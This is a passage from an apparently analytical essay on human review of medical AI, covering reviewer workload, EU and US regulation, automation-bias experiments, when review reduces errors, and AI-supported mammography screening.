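Three reviewers give the insurer 24 hours of review time a day, or 43 seconds for each of the 2,000 recommendations. The four minutes per check is an assumption, but even one-minute checks would take more than four people. The three reviewers could instead check 360 files properly and leave the other 1,640 unread. If 40 of the 2,000 recommendations were wrong, a random selection of 360 would contain about seven of them. Checking the riskiest files would find more, provided the insurer can identify them.

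Review also reduces the time savings that justified the software. If a case takes six minutes without AI and checking the AI's output takes four, the software saves only two minutes. Managers may be strongly tempted to shorten the check, because they see the saved time immediately but may not see the missed errors until months later, if ever.

The best-known example is the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each.

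Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the software was a simple matching tool without AI, that it sped up payment, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deprive anyone of care. A patient could still have to pay the bill. The case is several years old and can't show how insurers' doctors work with current AI. But it does show that a licensed doctor can sign off with almost no review, even with full authority to refuse.

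Hospitals face the same shortage of attention. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, told a panel that relying on a human in the loop as the main safeguard is unsustainable because people are bad at staying vigilant over algorithms and "there are not enough humans" (Becker's Health IT, 2026). Hiring more reviewers would help with the staff shortage but wouldn't make people better at staying vigilant.

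### Responsibility without control

Physicians and nurses interviewed in Germany expected to remain responsible for what an AI agent did, even if they had not made the decision themselves. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered the AI that participants already used and the agents they might work with later.

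Physicians talked more about accountability for bad outcomes, while nurses talked more about noticing errors and stepping in. One physician said he couldn't tell a patient, "The AI did it, not me." One nurse pointed out that a patient harmed by AI will come to the nurses, not the AI. Another expected never to feel finished, because the agent would keep working after her shift and she would wonder whether it needed her.

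Participants hoped that agents would take over paperwork and scheduling, but many also expected new work checking what the agents had done, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". Some participants feared slowly losing control over their own work, while others saw supervision as a new professional role.

The interviews mostly record expectations about agents rather than experience with them. Participants volunteered, and the interviewer gave everyone the same explanation of agentic AI beforehand, which may have shaped some answers. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common a view is among German clinicians. They are still good evidence that the person responsible for a harm may not have the means to prevent it. The weapons debate mostly didn't anticipate this problem, as people there feared that nobody would be responsible.

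That arrangement is unfair to the clinician and dangerous for patients. Once a nurse's name is on the approval, managers can believe that someone is checking, even though she has 43 seconds and cannot see the agent's reasons. The participants' demands were close to the four conditions. They wanted to know why an agent had acted and what they could do if they disagreed, and they wanted clear limits on what it could do alone. One nurse predicted that without training, staff would either reject the system or trust it blindly.

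### The EU AI Act

European law comes closest to requiring these conditions. The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as the hospital that uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect these to include many diagnostic tools, decision-support systems and triage algorithms, but not software that only schedules appointments.

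Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They should also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Oversight measures should match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a prescription agent that acts alone needs stronger measures than a tool that only suggests a diagnosis.

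*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* uses the example of software that reads prostate scans and rules out cancer in the clearest cases. Uncertain scans go to manual review. If the image is poor or the result doesn't fit the scan, the user should be able to override the software, send the case to a radiologist and record the reason. The user has to know both the software and how the clinic handles prostate scans.

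Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

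The two Articles deal fairly well with knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene, but contain much less about time. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough staff, and that reviewers can't effectively oversee 2,000 recommendations a day at 43 seconds each. That reading is reasonable, but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A hospital could train its three reviewers, give them a stop button and still leave them with an impossible workload.

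*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* calls the Act necessary but insufficient. The Act is mainly concerned with whether a system is safe to operate, and it mostly addresses providers and deployers. A provider could supply a working override and a hospital could appoint a trained overseer without the doctor treating a patient knowing that either exists. The paperwork would be in order, but tracing requires one person who both understands the system and answers for what it did to that patient, and there would be no such person.

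None of these high-risk duties apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues advised hospitals to be ready by August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients. The 2028 date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices, and therefore to much of the AI that hospitals use for diagnosis and treatment.

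Until then, European hospitals have to rely on older law, which is weaker on this point. According to the case study of prostate scans, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement for human oversight. Its general requirement for safety mechanisms could imply an override, but the regulation doesn't specify who should use it or what training they need.

Once the duties apply, national authorities can fine an organisation that breaks them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, and many European hospitals are public. A public hospital might therefore have the same duties as a private one but little financial reason to fulfil them.

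Human review can weaken a patient's legal position. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" and gives them a right to information about the logic involved. Ankolekar (2026) observes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that most clinical AI falls outside this rule because a clinician formally makes the decision. So a doctor who approves the AI's recommendation without reading it may take away the patient's claim to an explanation without adding any protection.

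### American rules

In the United States, the rules depend on what the software does and who uses it. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Makers must get most AI image readers through FDA review before selling them. They must also provide instructions for use and report serious problems. These requirements give a radiologist some knowledge of the product, but the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine and has no authority over how many scans she must read in an hour.

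Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. To qualify, software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on it. In its guidance, the FDA counts urgency against the exemption, because a clinician in a hurry can't review the reasons. This is one of the few American rules that take the reviewer's time into account.

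The exemption substitutes the clinician's review for the regulator's. That makes sense if the clinician examines the reasons for each recommendation. But the test is whether the software lets a professional examine them, and the FDA doesn't check in hospitals whether anyone does. If doctors approve everything unread, neither they nor the FDA has checked the recommendations. The invented hospital's dose proposals might qualify, but its automatic renewals are much less likely to, because no professional reviews them first.

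Many other systems get little federal scrutiny. BMJ Future Health notes that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments, and that these scores and the general-purpose text generators used in primary care are often unregulated. Ambient documentation, the most common AI use in the 2025 survey of American hospitals, usually counts as record-keeping rather than as a medical device, so the doctor who signs the note may be the only safeguard.

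Private bodies give hospitals some of the most direct advice on AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, train staff, assess risk and bias, and monitor quality after a system goes live, which would make someone at each hospital responsible for knowing what its AI does. The guidance also covers privacy, data security and the confidential reporting of safety events.

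The guidance gives hospitals a plan, but it doesn't set staffing levels for review, and because it is voluntary, hospitals face no penalty for ignoring it. The Joint Commission has more influence than most organisations that issue voluntary guidance, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal requirements. If the advice became part of the accreditation standards, hospitals would have a strong reason to follow it.

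States have gone furthest in requiring human review when insurers deny care. Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before a health plan denies it as medically unnecessary. According to Knight, the director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A similar California law, in effect since 2025, reserves such decisions for physicians and other qualified professionals. Insurers in both states can still use AI to gather records and suggest an outcome.

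Arizona's law is the only rule here that comes close to guaranteeing reviewers enough time, because it is hard to see how anyone could individually review a file and exercise independent judgement in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum review time either, so a regulator would have to prove case by case that a review was too short. The law also covers only denials on grounds of medical necessity, so it doesn't apply when an AI wrongly approves a dangerous treatment or rejects a claim because of a coding error. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, since federal law governs those plans.

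Meaningful human review can be hard to prove in practice. Knight writes that most insurers can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data, rules and recommendation as they stood that day. She recommends storing all three. CureIS Healthcare, the vendor that produced her article, has an interest in insurers worrying about this, but her point is sound. If an insurer updates its rules in April and a patient appeals against a denial from March, no one can judge the March review by the April rules.

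The table compares what each rule secures.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Ability to intervene | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, through design | Only by implication | Left to the hospital | Yes, override and stop | Fines once the duties apply in 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, through training | "Support", with no minimum | Yes | Partly, through monitoring and suspension | The same fines, with national rules for public bodies |
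| FDA device rules | Partly, through instructions | No | No | Depends on the product | FDA action, mainly against manufacturers |
| FDA decision-support exemption | Yes, reasons must be open to review | Partly, urgent uses may not qualify | Assumed | Assumed | The FDA can treat software that doesn't qualify as a device |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Yes, through training | No | Partly, through governance | Partly, through monitoring | None, the guidance is voluntary |
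| Arizona's HB 2175 | Partly, through individual review | By implication | Yes | Yes, for denials it covers | State supervision of health plans |

No rule in the table fixes how long a review should take, so the hospital or insurer decides. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* suggests that an institution put in writing who reviews the AI's decisions, when they do it, what information they get, what they may override and how they record it. A hospital can also set a review time and check it against its logs. If the policy allows four minutes per dose change and the average approval takes nine seconds, the medicines committee knows before a patient is injured that the review isn't happening.

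### Can small hospitals afford it?

A common objection to all this is cost. In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the AI Act, and respondents worried about money and administrative work. Abulibdeh argues that clinicians already work under constraints that keep them from questioning algorithms properly. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues similarly against relying on the clinician in the loop, which is least realistic in rushed and poorly funded settings. If only rich hospitals can supervise AI, strict rules might leave rural patients without useful tools.

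The time needed for review shrinks with the number of cases, so part of the objection is weaker than it looks. If a rural hospital's agent makes 40 proposals a day and each takes four minutes to check, review takes 160 minutes, or a third of one pharmacist's shift. The work that doesn't shrink is a bigger problem. Someone has to evaluate the product before the hospital buys it, train the staff and be reachable at any hour to halt it, which takes about as much work for 40 proposals as for 2,000.

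One answer is to move those fixed costs to organizations that can spread them over many hospitals. Price wants policy-makers to rely less on individual clinicians, which would leave more of the checking to vendors, regulators and larger institutions. Article 14 already shifts some of the burden by requiring the provider to build in the override. Dennstädt and colleagues want hospitals to treat a purchase as a partnership in which both the hospital and the vendor have obligations for as long as the system runs. But the vendor has to agree to this, and a small hospital has little bargaining power over a company that supplies hundreds of others.

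Hospitals can also share the work. A group of rural hospitals could pay for one evaluation of a product they all use, and share a night pharmacist who can halt the agent at any of them. Each hospital would still have to check the product on its own patients, since a system that works in a city may do worse in a farming district. Dennstädt and colleagues expect national authorities to offer guidance documents, workshops and advice.

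A hospital that can't manage even this can either buy the tool and not let it act alone, or do without it. That seems right for the prescription agent, because the alternative is a pharmacist who renews prescriptions more slowly. It is much harder to say the same about an image reader in a hospital with no radiologist at night. Nobody there can properly check the software when it marks a probable brain bleed, but without it, the scan may wait until morning.

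## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Even a hospital with a radiologist on duty all night relies on her to notice when the AI that reads its scans is wrong. In experiments, doctors often miss the AI's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right, though they usually still do better with AI than without it. Long experience helps them miss fewer mistakes but doesn't always remove the problem.

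### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when a pharmacist approves an overdose because the prescription agent proposed it. She makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine didn't flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a small tumour because the software put no mark on the scan. Omissions are harder to guard against because the reviewer has nothing in front of her to disagree with.

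In the clearest experiment on errors of commission, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a grade for each one, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

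| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. No hospital would keep using an AI that misread 30% of images, so the percentages show how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often patients would be harmed by one. Rarer errors may be even harder to catch. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes mistakes.

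Experience helped more in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless spot as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions.

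Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tested how people read mammograms when AI misses a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the tool.

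Surprisingly, the same readers did better with the AI even on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% with it and 21% without it. The tool showed a suspicion score with each mark, so a low score may have reassured them. Chen's team concluded that vendors should concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false mark. But a hospital can't solve the problem just by lowering the tool's threshold, because more marks take longer to check. Readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

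*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested written advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the model's ordinary recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These scores average all six cases, so the loss on the three faulty ones was presumably larger. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

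*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it. But the size of the effect varies a lot. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. It contrasts this with an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

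Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. Researchers could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

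### When does a reviewer help?

A reviewer can do harm as well as good, because she can reject a correct output. Whether review reduces errors depends on three rates:

- $e$ is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong.
- $d$ is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- $f$ is the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils.

Without review, the error rate is $e$. With review, it is $e(1-d) + (1-e)f$, which counts the wrong outputs she missed and the right ones she changed. Review therefore reduces errors only if

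$$e \cdot d > (1-e) \cdot f$$

Suppose the prescription agent gets 5% of its dose proposals wrong, and the pharmacist corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. She then corrects 2% of all proposals ($e \cdot d$) and spoils 2.85% ($(1-e) \cdot f$), so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%. She adds more errors than she removes because she sees nineteen right proposals for every wrong one. For review not to raise the error rate, she would have to correct at least 57% of the wrong proposals or spoil no more than about 2.1% of the right ones.

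One experiment provides enough data to apply the formula to real doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

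According to the published counts, the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions ($e$ = 12.5%). The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92 ($d$ ≈ 34%) and wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right ($f$ ≈ 10%). Using the AI's answers unchanged would have produced 92 errors instead of the physicians' 128.

The table shows these results per 1,000 outputs, along with some variations on the pharmacist.

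| Case | AI errors before review | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist, AI wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
| Same pharmacist, AI wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| Same pharmacist, AI wrong 20% of the time | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| Same pharmacist, AI wrong 5% of the time, but she reviews only the 100 least certain outputs, which contain 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
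| Physicians in the skin disease experiment | 125 | 42 | 91 | 174 |

The better the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. The same pharmacist who reduces a poor system's errors more than triples those of an excellent one. Reviewing only the cases the AI is uncertain about works much better, but this depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it gets wrong.

The physicians in the skin disease experiment started from their own answer, and they spoiled most of the right outputs by keeping their own wrong answer. A pharmacist who starts from the agent's proposal would probably spoil fewer right outputs but also catch fewer wrong ones. A hospital therefore has to measure $d$ and $f$ in its own workflow instead of taking them from a published study.

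Counting errors also ignores how serious they are. If the pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner and wrongly delays a harmless renewal by a day, the number of errors stays the same, although she may have saved a life. In the 5% example, review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are on average at least 1.4 times as harmful as those she adds. Reviewers may well be better at spotting gross errors than subtle ones, which would favour review, but this should be measured too, since a confident and well-written proposal can contain a gross error.

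### Why human and AI together often lose to AI alone

Results like that of the skin disease experiment are common. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

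*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that such results contradict what specialists in medical computing call the fundamental theorem of informatics, which holds that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. It adds that these studies cover only part of a doctor's work and that many participants had never used an advanced language model. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' broader analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

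Automation bias is only part of the explanation. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, yet giving them its output didn't improve their average accuracy. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, attributes this to "automation neglect", in which radiologists give the AI's output too little weight. He proposes having the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

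Automation neglect makes the usual advice to distrust AI less helpful than it sounds. A warning that makes doctors more sceptical of all the AI's outputs would raise $d$, but it would also raise $f$, which applies to far more cases. Reviewers need help telling the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones.

### Can better design help?

Training is the most popular remedy, but the trial in Pakistan is discouraging. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and faulty advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without the course. Still, hospitals shouldn't expect an afternoon of training to solve the problem.

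Better evidence supports showing reviewers how uncertain the AI's advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

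The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the gain. Researchers also inserted the errors deliberately. Three independent models may easily spot such an error in a fourth model's answer, but they may share the mistakes that language models make on their own, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer.

Explanations don't always protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes, and citations can make clinicians more likely to accept them. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them. In the skin disease experiment, physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time when they thought a citation supported it and 34% when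 they thought none did. Of the physicians who had first answered correctly, 92% resisted a wrong answer from the AI when they thought no citation supported it, but only 35% resisted one they thought a citation supported.

The last figure comes from just 23 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The effect is still plausible, because a passage about the right disease and drug looks like proof even if it doesn't establish the dose. The researchers suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

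Asking doctors for their own judgement first is meant to stop them from starting with the AI's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote their own first. The AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly better than either group using it.

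The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's view first did significantly better, by 8.9 points, so having physicians give their own view first can lower their performance when the AI is good. The trial didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so it can't show whether going first helps physicians when the AI is wrong, which is the main reason for doing it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of matching photographs of faces, cites preliminary evidence that going first reduces reliance on wrong advice.

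Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem when the physician went first: seeing the physician's diagnoses influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, that analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had seen them, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to have the doctor and the AI each answer without seeing the other's diagnoses.

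More time may do less than expected to stop reviewers from deferring to the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue. Out of 560 judgements, AI advice led them to correct 29 wrong ones and abandon 38 right ones. They abandoned right judgements in about 7% of cases with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. Reviewers still need enough time, since one with 43 seconds per file can't check it at all, but having enough time doesn't make them independent of the AI.

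### The case against the clinician in the loop

If human review often fails, relying on it may do more harm than good because it stops people from looking for a better safeguard. In a *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues call human review largely symbolic and stress that clinicians often defer to an algorithm even when other information contradicts it. They think it is unrealistic and possibly dangerous for oversight to depend on a person always being available in poorer countries, where one clinician may have an enormous number of patients.

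The experiments support much of this, though "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. In the skin disease experiment, physicians kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it. But they had no patients waiting, and a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has no time to form her own answer.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. Clinicians should treat the AI's output as one opinion among several, communities should govern these systems and be able to suspend harmful ones, and liability should move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. The collaborative version of GPT-4 resembles the first remedy and did fairly well. Community governance would catch harms that can't be seen by reviewing single cases, if the community gets the data.

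*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that human review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In the paper's example, a specialist sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

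This gives her a reason to follow the AI even when she is paying attention. Accepting a false alarm carries little risk for her, while overriding a true one could lead to a court case. Neither better training nor a traffic light would change that incentive. The hospital could change it by promising to support doctors who override the AI for documented reasons, and by sharing the liability.

It makes little sense to leave the final responsibility with the doctor alone, because the developer knows more about how often the system fails. Threatening doctors with blame doesn't make them better at detecting a hidden fault. A developer could argue that responsibility keeps doctors alert, and Dratsch has suggested, according to the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias decreases when users feel accountable for their decisions. That may be true of a radiologist who has time to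 look at the scan again.

### Can some tasks do without a reviewer?

Michael Pfeffer, the chief information and digital officer of Stanford Health Care, said that keeping a person in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case, because physicians increasingly trust AI and won't check every summary and citation (Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*). He considers people essential when someone has to act, such as when an AI detects that a patient is short of fluids. The Regulatory Review reports that Price wants regulators to evaluate some medical AI as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. Until then, he would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined roles.

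The best evidence that hospitals can safely reduce human review comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process in which an AI first scored the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader.

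Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the process reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always good, since some would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, is more telling. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

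Several reports describe this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference could be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that anything under 20% more would count as no worse, so the trial succeeded, though the top of the range was close to that limit. Screening with AI also found a significantly higher share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without more false alarms.

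This result and that of the Nottingham experiment, in which readers with AI missed far more cancers, can both be true. The experiment was designed around the AI's failures, and 14 of its 60 cases were cancers the tool had overlooked. Such cases are a tiny fraction of ordinary screening, where the AI's help on the other cases can outweigh the harm. A woman whose cancer the AI misses may still be worse off, even if the programme as a whole improves.

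MASAI supports removing the second radiologist for most women's mammograms. Jessie Gommers, its first author, says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study doesn't support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist still read every examination. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists.

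Large non-randomised programmes elsewhere had similar results. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false alarms fell. Only one of the major studies, ScreenTrustCAD, tested the AI by itself. In this prospective trial, AI and radiologists assessed the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, close enough to count as no worse. One radiologist with AI found 4% more than two radiologists.

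Screening is unusually well suited to this. Every woman gets the same test, a false alarm leads to further tests before any treatment, and doctors eventually learn which cancers the programme missed. The prescription agent has none of these advantages, because its patients differ widely, its wrong doses take effect at once, and a patient who bleeds at home may never appear in the hospital's figures. MASAI is a good reason to test whether a reviewer is necessary, but it doesn't show that the answer is the same for every task.

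### What is the reviewer for?

A hospital that has a pharmacist review the AI's proposals only to improve accuracy should check whether she improves it. The hospital could add some proposals it knows are wrong to her queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many she catches. A second pharmacist could recheck a sample of the proposals she rejected or changed. These two checks would give the hospital its own values of $d$ and $f$. If she adds more errors than she removes, the hospital could improve the screen she works with or send her only the doubtful cases.

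But accuracy is only one reason to have a human reviewer. The trials grade every decision against a correct answer, so they can't account for cases where the patient's wishes change that answer. For example, the woman with terminal cancer who stopped taking her cholesterol tablets needs someone with the authority to tell the agent to stop.

The trials also test a fixed system, but hospital software changes. Suppose an update removes the kidney check and the share of wrong dose proposals jumps from 5% to 30%. The pharmacist who was adding more errors than she removed last week now removes about 120 per 1,000 proposals and adds 21, assuming she is still paying attention after months with little to find. If the hospital had already removed her, it would need another way to notice the change and stop the agent, such as an alarm when doses drift from their usual pattern and a person on every shift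 who can respond to it.

Accountability doesn't require anyone to read each case. A patient who receives the wrong drug needs someone who can explain the error, put it right and prevent another. The medicines committee that approved the agent and the vendor that built it can do most of that better than a pharmacist who saw the proposal for nine seconds. The hospital should name those people before it stops requiring the pharmacist's approval, because her signature may be the only record of who was responsible.

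## Can a hospital switch its AI off and keep treating patients?

A hospital that finds its prescription agent proposing dangerous doses will want to stop it within minutes. To do that safely, it has to meet four requirements:

1. Staff notice that the system is wrong.
2. Someone on duty has the authority to stop it.
3. The stop works technically, even if the software runs on a vendor's computers.
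4. Care continues without the AI.

Patients can be at risk if any one of them is missing. If staff take a month to notice a fault, an off switch can't protect patients during that month. A hospital that has let its night pharmacists go may reasonably decide that a faulty agent is better than none.

### Noticing that the system is wrong

Hospitals can use a weak AI system for years. In 2018, Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a risk score built into its health record software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan published an independent test in which the model missed 67% of sepsis cases.

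Epic had reported much better figures. A common measure of a risk score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three independent studies and got 0.65. Results varied between tests from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure could not know where in that range its own result would fall.

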